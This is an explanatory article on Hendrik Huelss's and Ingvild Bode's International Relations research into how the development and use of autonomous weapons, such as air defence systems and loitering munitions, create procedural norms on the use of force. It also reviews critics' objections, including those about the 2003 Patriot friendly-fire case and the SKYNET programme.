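# Hendrik Huelss on how autonomous weapons reshape international norms

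## Who Hendrik Huelss is and what the debate is about

Hendrik Huelss is a scholar of International Relations at the University of Southern Denmark who studies autonomous weapons and international norms, the standards by which states and armed forces judge what is appropriate. He argues, mostly in joint work with the political scientist Ingvild Bode, that militaries set standards for the use of force when they develop, test and use weapons, while diplomats are still negotiating over those weapons. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (Bode and Huelss 2022) places this activity outside both treaty-making and customary law, which requires a general practice that states accept as law.

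"Appropriate" is descriptive here. In *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, a feature for the European Research Council, Ruigrok (2026) reports Bode's example of slavery, which was a norm, though an abhorrent one, because people once considered it normal and acceptable. Saying that the use of a weapon has created a norm therefore does not defend the weapon.

Researchers can study many weapons that are already in use. In *Weaponised artificial intelligence and use of force norms*, Bode (2020) put the number of systems that could already track targets autonomously at more than 130. They include air defence systems and loitering munitions, weapons that circle over an area, search for a target and destroy it by crashing into it.

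### From EU policy to weapons

Huelss took degrees in Potsdam and London and a doctorate in Copenhagen, then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Kent from 2016 to 2020. In some of his articles from those years, he examined what happens to a political ideal when an administration implements it, looking at the European Union's human rights policy and its programmes for women after the Arab Spring. In 2018, he and Bode, then a lecturer at Kent, applied this question to weapons in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*.

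Both then moved to the Center for War Studies in Odense, where Huelss was assistant professor. The Center's older staff page, *Hendrik Huelss*, still gives that title, but the current University of Southern Denmark profile lists Huelss as associate professor. The staff page dates Huelss's post as senior researcher in the AutoNorms project from August 2020 to July 2023, though the newer profile still lists Huelss as affiliated with the project.

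The European Research Council gave Bode's project, AutoNorms, a starting grant of just under €1.5 million to study how AI in weapons changes norms on the use of force. CORDIS's *The role of AI in warfare*, the project's entry in the EU's research database, lists four countries (the United States, China, Japan and Russia) and four settings in which norms might form: the military, transnational politics, technology with both civilian and military uses, and the popular imagination. A later report, CORDIS's *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, adds France and India.

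Secrecy makes such research difficult. The Odense team cannot observe Russian or Chinese exercises, so it reads manufacturers' brochures and press releases, compares military systems with better documented civilian ones, and talks to diplomats and officials on the sidelines of UN meetings, as Ruigrok describes. The team also learns from accidents, because people speak more openly after a system has fired on its own side. A follow-up project, AutoPractices, ran from June 2024 to December 2025 and aimed to turn the findings into political practice, according to the Center for War Studies' *AutoPractices* page.

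Huelss still publishes alone as well as with the team. The profile at the University of Southern Denmark lists three solo pieces from 2025: an article on vision and "AI" in the US military, a book chapter on how military practices contest norms, and a short online essay on Google, military AI and the Trump administration. In December 2025, Huelss and Bode published a handbook chapter on AI and expertise in International Relations. Huelss also participates in HuMach, a project led by Bode on how people and machines share agency in military AI, which runs until July 2028.

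### Autonomy and the control loop

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Bode and Huelss take this wording from Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and the US Department of Defense used almost the same words in its 2012 directive on the subject. Bode and Huelss focus on the "critical functions" of targeting: identifying, tracking, prioritising, selecting and engaging a target. They set aside other things a machine may do without help, such as steering itself or checking its own condition.

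Autonomous and automated systems differ in how far a person can predict what they will do. Under the British Ministry of Defence's 2017 definitions, an automated system responds to its sensors by following fixed rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. The ministry defines an autonomous system as one that understands its commander's intent, perceives its surroundings and chooses among several courses of action. Its overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

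The British government sets a very high bar by requiring an autonomous weapon to understand "higher-level intent". Bode and Huelss object that this arguably defines away the problems of the weapons likely to arrive soon. They also criticize the American distinction between autonomous and "semi-autonomous" weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon may perform every step of an attack autonomously, provided that a human operator has selected the target or group of targets, and the directive hardly explains what selecting means. These definitions matter because a government that defines autonomy narrowly enough can support a ban without giving anything up. Existing weapons are also hard to fit into the categories. South Korea's SGR-A1, a stationary sentry robot used at the Demilitarized Zone, has heat and motion sensors and an automatic firing system. In theory it can detect, select and shoot a person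 unaided, but it is unclear how easily its operators could switch it to such a mode.

Many writers describe the human role in terms of a loop. A person "in the loop" controls the weapon directly, as the pilot of a remote-controlled drone does. A person "on the loop" watches the system and can override it. When the human is "out of the loop", the system operates with nobody overseeing it.

The picture is useful but crude. As Heyns pointed out, people make decisions both when they approve a particular strike and long before, when they program the system. Bode and Huelss add that the place of the decision may matter less than its quality. They cite the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who distinguishes five levels of supervision. Three of these levels all involve a human but give that person very different amounts of control: at one, the person deliberates about a specific target before starting an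 attack; at another, the person picks from a list that a program suggests; at a third, the program picks and the person has a limited time to veto.

"Meaningful human control" is the demand that human control be real and not merely formal. The phrase has become important in the talks states have held since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), partly because delegates could not agree on the definition of an autonomous weapon and could discuss human control instead. The phrase is also vague, and Bode and Huelss expect militaries to settle much of its meaning in practice. In April 2026 Bode was still hoping for binding international law.

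### The theories Huelss argues against

Huelss and Bode belong broadly to constructivism, the school of International Relations which holds that shared ideas and expectations, as well as power and wealth, shape what states do. They disagree with how other constructivists have explained where norms come from.

The best-known account is the norm life cycle, which Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink proposed in 1998. Orchard and Wiener (2023) describe its stages in *Norms and Norm Contestation*. A norm first emerges when "norm entrepreneurs", people who campaign for a new standard, get an issue onto the international agenda. Some states adopt the standard early and lead others to follow, out of a wish for legitimacy and self-esteem and under pressure to conform. When a critical mass of states has joined, the norm passes a tipping point. In the last stage, states internalise the norm, taking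 it for granted and complying almost automatically.

Orchard and Wiener criticise the model for assuming that a norm's meaning stays fixed once international institutions have adopted it. They also think it leaves too little room for people inside states who reinterpret or resist the norm. Huelss's criticism overlaps with theirs but concerns a different stage, when an administration carries the norm out and what the entrepreneurs intended may be lost or changed.

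Antje Wiener's work starts from contestation. Norms guide behaviour, but people also make and remake them, and always dispute what they mean. Wiener sorts norms into three types: fundamental norms such as human rights or the rule of law, organising principles such as transparency, and standardised procedures such as qualified majority voting. Bode and Huelss borrow this typology but criticise its hierarchy because, on their reading, it treats procedures as mere means of carrying out fundamental norms, with little ethical content of their own. They think influence can also run upwards, from procedure to principle. They also object that in Wiener's account people dispute norms already stated openly, so the analysis still begins with debate.

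This last charge is only partly fair, at least to the theory in its present form. Orchard and Wiener count resistance through behaviour as contestation, and they allow that people may contest a norm without noticing, by understanding it differently from everyone else. They also describe "habitual validation", in which members of a group come to accept a norm through regular dealings with one another, without ever negotiating it. That is close to what Huelss sees in military routine. But the contestation that Orchard and Wiener call key to generating normative change is "proactive" and proceeds by repeated discussion. The two camps still disagree about whether a routine that nobody discusses can produce a new norm, or can only confirm and disturb existing ones.

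### What happens to a norm after the decision

Huelss developed this argument in *After decision-making* (2017), before writing about weapons. It starts from how any large organisation divides its work: politicians agree on a norm, and officials then have to turn it into something they can measure, fund and report on. Huelss calls this second step operationalisation and argues that it gives the norm much of its substance. For instance, officials can turn gender equality into a count of girls enrolled in school or a school building for girls in a rural district, though the politicians may have had neither in mind.

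Huelss thinks theories that stress habit also fail to capture this. A favourite example in that literature is the goalkeeper who dives to save a penalty without thinking. Officials who run a funding programme for seven years have time to reflect, but they seldom reflect on their techniques because indicators and evaluation forms look like neutral tools.

The theory behind the argument comes from Michel Foucault's lectures on "governmentality", the techniques and ways of reasoning by which authorities manage populations. Foucault distinguished "normation", in which an authority starts with a model of correct behaviour and trains people to fit it, from "normalisation", in which it measures a population, finds the average, and uses the distribution as the standard. Normalisation thus turns normality, what people usually do, into normativity, what they ought to do.

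School tests show the mechanism most clearly. Everyone in government supports good education without needing to define it. The OECD's PISA study tests students in some 70 economies and sets the OECD average at 500 points. Huelss argues that "good" then comes to mean scoring well relative to 500, with little regard for differences between countries. Ministries use the scores to plan reforms that will improve them. Huelss calls this a feedback loop, because the technique that officials chose to carry out a norm now informs politicians' idea of the norm itself.

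The article's main case, a messier one, is the European Instrument for Democracy and Human Rights, a fund with €1.332 billion for 2014 to 2020. It was one of the EU's tools for meeting its treaty commitment to advance human rights in the wider world. The fund paid for projects through competitive calls for proposals, so officials needed criteria for choosing projects and judging their results. To guide the choice of projects, EU delegations issued guidelines whose examples of eligible work were as loose as "awareness raising public communication". To judge results, the programme listed indicators such as the number of advocacy and training activities supported, the average time taken to process a request for emergency help, and the number of human rights defenders protected.

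These figures mostly record what the EU itself did. Huelss points out that if the number of protected defenders doubles, this could mean better protection or worse persecution, and the indicator doesn't show which. Activists whose cases no professional organisation reports receive no money and don't appear in the results. When officials use outside ratings, such as Freedom House's scale from one to seven, they also adopt someone else's definition of freedom.

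The case convincingly supports one half of the theory by showing that "human rights" in the treaty and "human rights" in the evaluation sheet are different things. It supports the other half less well. Huelss found that the EU applied neither a fixed model nor a statistical norm consistently, and that its indicators looked largely random. Foucault's concept of normalisation would lead one to expect an average that becomes a standard, as with PISA. The article also largely asserts the feedback loop, without tracing any indicator to a meeting where it changed ministers' minds. Huelss relies on programme documents and funding guidelines, calls the case an illustration, and asks for researchers to observe officials at work. Huelss also concedes that letting such numbers into decisions is itself a political act.

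Still, the idea is relevant to autonomous weapons, because an engineer who has to express "attack only combatants" as a set of sensor readings faces much the same task as the official with the evaluation form. Bode had commented on drafts of the article, and Bode and Huelss cite it when they argue that autonomous weapons may favour procedural norms that nobody has debated in public. These norms are standards of what works well within an organisation.

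### From single weapons to algorithmic warfare

By 2023 the group had widened its subject. In *Algorithmic Warfare* (2023), Bode, Huelss, Anna Nadibaidze, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Tom Watts reviewed the social science literature on the use of algorithms in international armed conflict and sorted it into four debates. The first is about strategic stability, roughly the risk that new technology upsets the balance between rival powers. The other three are about the ethics of such warfare, its relation to the laws and norms of war, and the popular images of AI, including killer robots, that influence how people think about it.

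The change of label mattered because a study of autonomous weapons must first decide which weapons qualify, and so faces the same dispute over definitions that slowed the diplomats down. *Algorithmic Warfare* covers automated, autonomous and AI technologies together. That makes sense if the concern is human control, because an old rule-following system can also make a weapon too complex for its operator to understand. The article presents the field as a research programme with open questions and calls for more work across disciplines. As a review, it adds little new evidence about any weapon.

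The wider frame also included AI decision-support systems, programs that help commanders find and choose targets but do not fire weapons. A program that only recommends a target falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, even if a person approves the recommendation quickly. In April 2025 Bode, Huelss and colleagues sent the UN Secretary-General a submission on these systems, warning that the international debate about them was underdeveloped. Watts and Ølgaard (2026), in *The Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, call for research on algorithmic warfare to pay more attention to such systems in current conflicts.

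## How the use of weapons can create norms without negotiation

People who work with a program develop routines, whether it fires a weapon or only recommends a target. In their 2018 article, Bode and Huelss explain how such routines could become international norms even if no diplomat has discussed them. Armed forces build routines around the advantages a weapon offers. In time, people come to see these routines as the proper way to operate, which changes what they think the higher rules of war require. Other states then feel pressure to follow.

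### From advantage to routine

Some of the advantages concern information and speed. An autonomous weapon can process more data than a human operator, who may be overwhelmed by the volume. If a person supervises the weapon from a distance, it has to transmit its sensor data and wait for the person to send back a decision. From a purely operational point of view, this supervision causes delay, and an enemy can interfere with the communications link.

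Bode and Huelss also cite the safety of troops and the cost of employing them. The US Department of Veterans Affairs spent an estimated $213 billion on medical and disability payments between 2001 and 2016, and the further cost is projected to reach $1 trillion by 2053. They call the advantages "perceived" because an armed force can act on the belief that machines are faster or cheaper before anyone has shown that they are.

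Bode and Huelss explain how an advantage becomes a norm using a distinction from the organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen. People following a "logic of consequences" choose by weighing results, while people following a "logic of appropriateness" ask what someone in their position ought to do. Bode and Huelss expect what people do for its results to shape what they later consider appropriate. For instance, a crew might at first let software pick targets because it saves seconds. If some years later the crew regards an officer who insists on checking each target as badly trained, it has a procedural norm.

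### Two standards of appropriateness

Bode and Huelss distinguish two spheres in which people judge whether an action is appropriate. "Legal-public appropriateness" covers fundamental norms such as human rights and the limits on the use of force, along with public expectations of accountability and transparency. "Procedural-organisational appropriateness" covers what an organisation such as an army values: efficiency, discipline, obedience to orders, survival and defeating the enemy. In this second sphere, an action is appropriate if it follows the correct procedure, whatever the procedure contains.

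A practice can meet both standards. Protecting a country's own soldiers, for example, is both efficient and popular. Autonomous weapons would also meet both if they turned out to kill fewer civilians, and some supporters already present them as a more humane way to fight. But Bode and Huelss think the standards often conflict, and they expect the procedural one to become more influential.

This expectation explains why Bode and Huelss reverse Antje Wiener's hierarchy of norms. A fundamental norm is so general that somebody has to decide what it requires in a particular case, and that decision is often made in the procedure. In Wiener's typology, procedures also attract little ethical argument. Bode and Huelss think this can make procedures more powerful, since few people outside the organisation that uses them examine them.

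*Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality* (Bode and Huelss, 2024) discusses "target profiles", the patterns of sensor data, such as a heat shape or a radar signature, that a weapon treats as a target. A broad profile misses fewer real targets but also matches more people and objects that nobody meant to attack, so designers have to choose an acceptable error rate. International law obliges armies to distinguish civilians from combatants but doesn't specify this rate, so the designers' choice partly determines what the duty means in practice.

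### Drone strikes and customary law

In 2018 there was little public record of how armies used autonomous weapons, so Bode and Huelss illustrated the argument with armed drones, which people fly by remote control. The United States had used them for years to kill suspected terrorists, including in countries where it was not officially at war. Supporters said drones were precise and kept American troops out of danger. Bode and Huelss argue that these claims about military efficiency gave the strikes public legitimacy and pushed aside doubts about their legality. They cite a 2013 poll in which 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets "deemed a threat to the US". They add that other governments can now use the same freedom to act.

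Bode and Huelss do not claim that the strikes created customary law. That would take a dense and consistent practice among states and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires or permits the practice. Only a few states had such weapons, and there was no settled belief that the law required or permitted the strikes. American officials invoked an "unwilling or unable" test, under which a state may strike an armed group on foreign soil if the local government will not or cannot deal with it, but the test fell short of both requirements. Bode and Huelss maintain that the strikes still mattered because they created a status quo that is hard to challenge. Bode's *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices* (2023) distinguishes the "state practice" that lawyers look for from the "state practices" that sociologists study, which include any patterned way in which states do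 things.

The drone example has two weaknesses. The poll shows that Americans approved of the strikes, but fear of terrorism could explain their approval as well as the use of drones could. Drone strikes are also an odd example of a norm that emerged without debate, because American governments publicly defended them as self-defence. For this reason, Bode later treated targeted killing as a largely "deliberative" practice, and used human control over weapons as the example of a practice that develops out of public view. The drone case supports the narrower claim that repeated use combined with public justification can loosen a legal standard.

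### Pressures against autonomy

Armed forces also have their own reasons to resist autonomous weapons. Bode and Huelss point out that militaries are organised around control, which makes giving control to a machine controversial. The US military cancelled several programmes after investing heavily in them, and the defence analyst Barry Watts wrote in 2007 of "a cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms". Large software programs can also behave in ways that none of their programmers foresaw.

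Machines are also poor at judging unusual situations. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected the report was wrong and did not pass it on as an attack. Bode and Huelss argue that an autonomous system working within programmed parameters could not have felt this suspicion.

Caution and control are procedural norms too, so we cannot predict from the theory alone which way military routine will develop. Bode and Huelss nevertheless expect autonomy to spread, because once one state has autonomous weapons, the others will fear falling behind. They quote a complaint in a 2011 British defence ministry paper that "our conceptual thinking lags behind the art of the currently possible". The quotation is evidence that the ministry worried about keeping up with technology, but weaker evidence that states adopt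 one another's standards of conduct, since a government can copy a rival's weapon and still write different rules for using it.

### "Silent" norm-making

In their 2022 book, Bode and Huelss call this process "silent norm-making". Much of the 2018 article concerned what autonomous weapons might do to norms, but in the book they write that silent norm-making "is already underway". To support this, they turn from drones to air defence systems, which have had automated targeting functions for decades.

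The book also distinguishes between the international legal order, which consists of rules, and a wider normative order, which includes the practices and interpretations that states accept even if nobody has written them down. This helps to explain how a norm might change while the law stays the same. For example, governments can treat more and more acts as self-defence without any change to the wording of the UN Charter. Bode argues that when the two orders diverge in this way, the law restrains states less.

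The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. States used submarines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons before they regulated them, so for a time practice was the only guide to their appropriate use. But states agreed to ban blinding lasers before the weapons were fully operational. In their 2024 essay, Bode and Huelss note that armies had used landmines widely since the Second World War, that public discussion began only in the 1970s, and that a treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. They present this as a typical lag between use and debate, but it also means that decades of routine use did not make the weapon accepted.

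### Norms that machines calculate

Huelss developed the theory further in two solo articles. *Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force* (2019) divides norms into three types. Legal norms prohibit, ethical norms prescribe what is morally right, and procedural norms grow out of what people normally do. The joint article had put law and public morality in one category. Separating them makes it easier to see how much the law leaves open, since an attack can be lawful but morally wrong.

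Procedures fill this gap. Some come from manuals and training courses, but according to Huelss, people more often establish them where guidelines are missing or by departing from guidelines. He considers procedural norms powerful because operators need something definite to follow, and legal and ethical norms are vague and distant by comparison. He also writes that procedural standards can "diffuse" into law and morality, but this remains a hypothesis because the short article does not trace any procedure through to a changed legal rule.

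The other article, Huelss's *Norms are what machines make of them* (online 2019, print 2020), applies Foucault's distinction between normation and normalisation to machines. Huelss had already used the distinction in his work on EU human rights policy. Normation starts from a fixed norm, a way of governing that Foucault called "discipline", while normalisation derives its norm from what is usual, which he called "security".

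In war, discipline resembles law as people usually picture it. Politicians decide who may be attacked, and soldiers check whether a person fits the description. Under security, a computer might instead learn how most people in a region travel and use their phones, and single out those who differ. Nobody has to decide beforehand what suspicious behaviour looks like. The threshold moves when the data change, so the norm "becomes a flexible technical benchmark", in Huelss's words.

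Foucault's "apparatus of security" is an arrangement of people, techniques and devices, so Huelss can apply the idea to remote-controlled drones as well as autonomous weapons. A drone's operator makes the decision, but bases it on a picture that software has filtered and assembled. Huelss considers the way people and machines work together more important than how autonomous the machine is.

### SKYNET

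The main example in both articles is SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that became public in 2015 when the news site The Intercept published leaked documents. According to Huelss, SKYNET applied machine learning to data on 55 million mobile phone users in Pakistan to find unusual patterns that might reveal couriers for terrorist networks. It flagged Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist, as a possible member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. The journeys and phone calls that had made him look suspicious were part of his investigative reporting.

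Huelss infers from this that SKYNET's calculation of how people in Pakistan normally moved served as the norm. In his view, people who deviated from it became potential targets of drone strikes, so a statistical procedure took over part of the political decision about whom it is right to kill. To connect the phone data with killing, Huelss cites "signature strikes", in which the United States attacked people for their pattern of behaviour without knowing who they were. He also quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, who said, "We kill people based on metadata." Metadata here means records such as who called whom, when and from where.

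This evidence shows that phone records and behaviour patterns played a part in American targeting, but not that a SKYNET result ever led to a strike. Huelss concedes that the information came from several sources, including conventional intelligence reports, and that finding the "best" targets from movement patterns "does not automatically translate into a kill list". In the other article, though, he writes that the question of who counts as a legitimate target is "delegated to an algorithm", which goes beyond what the case can support. Bode and Huelss were more careful in 2024, when they referred to SKYNET "tests" in which no machine made the decision to kill and argued that the algorithm still changed the quality of human control.

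A program that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 phone users would produce 5,500 false suspects among 55 million. People would have had to narrow the list, and their standards would have mattered at least as much as the software's.

SKYNET also fits Foucault's concept of security less closely than it seems to, and is probably best understood as a mixture of security and discipline. The leaked document's title, "Courier Detection via Machine Learning", suggests that the analysts were looking for a particular kind of person. If they began with an idea of how couriers travel and make calls, they were comparing people with a model, which is what Foucault meant by discipline. Huelss partly allows for this, writing that the search for anomalies is only a first step, after which a norm dividing normal from abnormal behaviour emerges.

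### Habit or norm?

People may repeat an action because it is convenient, because they are ordered to or because they have no alternative. A critic can therefore say that a military routine is only a habit until those involved believe it is right and would blame someone who did otherwise. Nina Tannenwald, who studied why states have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, defined a norm as "a shared expectation about behavior, a standard of right or wrong". Moritz Kütt and Jens Steffek wrote that a norm exists independently of the behaviour it guides. Bode and Huelss quote both definitions, but find the first too narrow and reject the second. Yet their own point about customary law strengthens the objection, because if there is no settled belief that the law permits drone strikes, some other belief has to make them a norm.

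Pratt (2019), in *From Norms to Normative Configurations*, raises a related problem for norm research in general. The officials behind the US targeted killing programme said that targeted killing was not assassination, rather than that the ban on assassination should end. A scholar who says that the old norm has died or changed therefore takes a side in the dispute under study. Pratt prefers to examine "normative configurations" instead of treating norms as separate units. These configurations are arrangements of practices that regulate actions, express values and leave room for dispute.

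Pratt agrees with Bode and Huelss that values are part of action and that means can reshape ends, but distrusts neat units like "a new procedural norm." By 2024 Bode and Huelss had moved somewhat closer to this view and often wrote of "normative substance" instead of separate norms.

Their best answer to the objection that procedures are mere habits is a convincing one. They argue that procedures also set standards for what people ought to do, because armies train people to follow them and judge people by them. Huelss notes, for instance, that a US missile crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 escaped blame because it had followed procedures. Bode calls this kind of rightness functional, and says that norms both define what is right and establish what is normal. She also accepts that not every practice produces a norm, and that a practice's weight depends on how many actors perform it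 and who they are.

The argument so far does not show that procedural norms change fundamental ones. Bode and Huelss say that researchers can separate normality from normativity in theory but rarely in practice, and that whether a norm shapes a practice or the practice shapes the norm is an empirical question. They admit that how the normal becomes normative needs much more study, and they leave open whether every norm involves an "ought". The admission is fair, but if their broad definition already counts any established routine as a norm, the claim that routines create norms cannot be wrong.

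Bode and Huelss describe four ways participants in a public debate can respond to an existing practice. They may criticise it, which can lead to change, or approve it, which encourages practitioners to continue. They may create new rules that some states ignore, so that two standards exist side by side, as with the 1970 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the 2021 treaty prohibiting them. Or they may not mention the practice at all.

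Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, examined the UN talks on autonomous weapons. She found that existing weapons with autonomous functions had already reduced people's role in particular decisions to use force, and had made this smaller role seem "appropriate" and "normal". Participants in the talks ignored this standard, distanced themselves from it or approved it, but did not scrutinise it. Approval comes closest to the missing belief, because a government that publicly defends a weapon's level of human control is saying that it is right, as well as usual. But the norm then comes partly from public debate. Silence is harder to interpret, since delegates may not have noticed the practice or may have wanted to avoid a quarrel.

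## What air defence, loitering munitions and machine vision show about human control

Accidents can break this silence, because investigators have to record what a crew did and judge whether it was right. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both men on board. Patriot is a ground-based system that finds aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. The system had misidentified the Tornado as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's own.

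### The Tornado and the one-minute decision

Huelss discussed the case in the 2019 article on appropriate force, relying on the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. According to the inquiry, Patriot crews were "trained to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". This crew had finished its training, but the course had focused on generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq or how to recognise false alarms. A person was in the loop but had little basis for doubting the system's output.

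The crew escaped blame because it had followed procedure. The US military kept the Patriot, and the deaths did not lead to a general dispute about autonomy in weapons. Huelss concludes from this that a procedural norm of acceptable human control had emerged, even though such control could not rule out deadly mistakes.

The first two observations have other explanations. An army can excuse a crew because it blames the procedure, and then change that procedure. It can also keep a flawed weapon because it has nothing better. A Pentagon advisory panel called the Patriot a "substantial success" that had apparently shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. Demand for the system remains high. The War Zone's *Overworked U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter* reported that one battalion had spent close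 to 500 days in the Middle East.

The inference therefore depends heavily on the claim that nobody seriously disputed the Patriot's autonomy, and there is good evidence against that claim. In July 2003, Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported on an Army briefing that recommended operating the systems manually and marking out safe areas for friendly aircraft. The briefing included the line "Every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units." (In air defence, an "autonomous" unit can also be one that has lost contact with its headquarters, so this line may concern communications as much as software.) Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* recounts that the Army Research Laboratory began a review in early 2004 at the request of the general in charge of air defence artillery, who was worried about crews' "unwarranted trust in automation".

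The advisory panel, a Defense Science Board task force (2005), went further and found that Patriots had too much autonomy, which likely contributed to the accidents, and that soldiers should have had a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. It also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine the Patriot's radar data with that of other sensors. Parts of the American military thus criticised the supposedly acceptable level of control within months, and the Pentagon's advisers rejected it within two years.

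A weaker version of Huelss's conclusion still holds. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the panel wrote that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzled why nobody had properly fixed it. The 2003 briefing likewise said that earlier exercises had shown the problem. Armed forces that know for years about a dangerous flaw in a weapon and keep using it are tolerating the flaw, even if they do not approve of it. To find out whether they kept tolerating it after 2003, a researcher would need to compare crew manuals and exercises from before and after the accident. Huelss's short article does not do this, and the recommendations alone don't show how crews operated afterwards.

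The causes of the accident are also in dispute. The flyingpenguin blog post *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire* states that the Tornado's identification system had lost power without the crew knowing, and that the battery lacked full communications. In CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the Army psychologist John Hawley described a complex mix of human and machine failures. Ding (2024) points to earlier decisions by procurement officials and contractors about how to develop the software. If Ding is right, the decisive choices came years before the battery crew had one minute to decide. That would fit the general thesis that developing weapons creates norms, but it would make the crew's routine less important. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly argues that once a system is in service, the conditions for meaningful oversight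 "are largely fixed".

### From one battery to a pattern

"The Future of Remote Warfare?", a 2021 book chapter by Bode and Huelss, relates the Tornado case to remote warfare, the practice of countering threats from a distance without sending large forces. The chapter also appeared online as E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*. It presents autonomous weapons as an extreme form of remote warfare that increases three kinds of distance. Physical distance keeps operators safe, which undermines the old moral idea that soldiers may kill one another because they all run a risk. Emotional distance separates operators from the experience of combat. Cognitive distance leaves them unable to doubt what the software reports, because they have no other source of information.

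Only cognitive distance fits the Tornado case well. The Patriot crew believed that a missile was heading for its own radar, so it was hardly fighting a riskless war. Bode and Huelss also acknowledge that physical distance is much older than AI.

In the chapter, Bode and Huelss give further evidence that the problem extends beyond the Patriot. Russia's S-400 air defence system can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at once, and they ask whether anybody can meaningfully supervise that. They also mention that the USS Vincennes, an American warship equipped with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In another example, Azerbaijan reportedly used an Israeli Harop loitering munition to attack a bus in 2016, killing seven people. The Harop can attack autonomously, but the chapter does not establish that it did so in this attack.

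Bode and Huelss quote the SpaceNews article on the panel's findings, but later write that nobody has questioned the use of the Patriot in relation to the fatal incidents. The contradiction is less stark if they mean that no states have questioned it. Governments keep such weapons out of the UN talks by calling them "semi-autonomous" or "legacy systems", so a lively dispute inside the Pentagon may not reach diplomats.

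The chapter ends with David Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new enough to control easily, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, and once the harms are apparent, control is slow and expensive. Bode and Huelss place AI weapons at the early stage, when the technology is still easy to guide. But they argue that decades of air defence have already created a norm, which would make it harder to establish a new one.

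Air defence became the main empirical case in Bode and Huelss's 2022 book. Commander Jason Highley of the US Navy, who reviewed the book for the Air Force's Air University, writes that chapter 5 uses five failures of modern air defence systems, including attacks on friendly forces, to argue that human control over these systems has become "meaningless". Bode had developed a similar argument with Tom Watts, but not Huelss, in the policy report "Meaning-less Human Control", which the Asser Institute's *DILEMA Lecture by Dr Ingvild Bode* describes.

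A sample of failures can show in detail how control breaks down, but not how often this happens or whether crews have more control on an ordinary day. This limitation matters for a theory in which norms grow out of what people normally do. There is a practical reason to rely on failures, since armies rarely publish accounts of uneventful shifts.

Highley complains that the book ignores the "much more numerous successes" of air defence, but the Patriot's record in Iraq is less reassuring than this suggests. According to the panel's figures, as Fox News reported them, Patriots shot down nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five of the targets they shot down were friendly. A full error rate would also count the friendly aircraft that flew past unharmed, and would be much lower.

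Friendly fire brought down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait in 2026. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* described a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible. It also cited a Wall Street Journal report in which anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 jet. The incident cannot count as a sixth failure of air defence until investigators settle the cause.

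### What the reviewers thought

Highley's most serious objection is that human error was a root cause in all five of the book's cases. On this view, the cases provide little evidence about autonomy and may even help its supporters, who hope that machines will correct human failings. Bode and Huelss had partly answered this in the 2021 chapter, where they treat the person and the machine as one arrangement. A crew that wrongly trusts a screen has made a human error, but its training and the design of the system made the error likely. This reply works for the Tornado, but if every failure is attributed to the whole arrangement, the cases can't show that more autonomy makes failures more common.

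Highley also denies that modern air defence is truly autonomous, because people design and program the systems beforehand, but by that standard no machine could be autonomous. Highley's points about Aegis are more useful. In its automatic modes, Highley writes, Aegis engages only as people have prescribed, its operators can switch those modes off at any time, and it can produce an unambiguous record afterwards of why it acted. These are real forms of control that many machine-learning systems do not offer. But they operate before and after an attack, or depend on an operator noticing in time that something is wrong.

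The book states that "the integration of autonomous features into air defence systems has not been questioned". Highley calls this hyperbolic, and the Army's briefing and the panel's findings support Highley. Highley also thinks the authors move from analysis into advocacy by implying that procedural norms are less legitimate than negotiated ones, without first showing the dangers of norms made outside negotiation. A reader could share the authors' preference and still accept this criticism. Highley suggests that the idea the authors criticise, that technology can solve the problems of war, might itself be a procedural norm.

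The review finds the prose heavy and compares the theoretical structure to a wobbling Jenga tower, but it praises the first chapter's survey of the UN debate and considers the concept of procedural norms novel.

Other reviewers were more favourable. Amelia Arsenault, reviewing Bode and Huelss in *International Journal*, highlights their point that some states deliberately promote vague rules, which helps to explain why formal talks fail to produce clear standards. The publisher's page for the book quotes the H-Net review, which calls it "pathbreaking" and credits it with outstanding knowledge of military operations. A review in the French journal *Politique étrangère* found it very relevant to understanding the militarisation of AI. Publishers choose such extracts to sell books, so they are poor evidence of what the reviewers thought of the air defence case.

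### Loitering munitions

Air defence systems mostly respond to approaching objects, whereas loitering munitions search for targets. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) is the AutoNorms project's main study of these weapons. Huelss is thanked only for commenting on drafts. The study covers 24 systems from companies in ten states, including eight Israeli systems and four American ones. At least 16 states had acquired some of these systems. Bode and Watts chose systems from established producers and newer ones such as Turkey and Poland, systems used in recent wars, and a few that never entered service.

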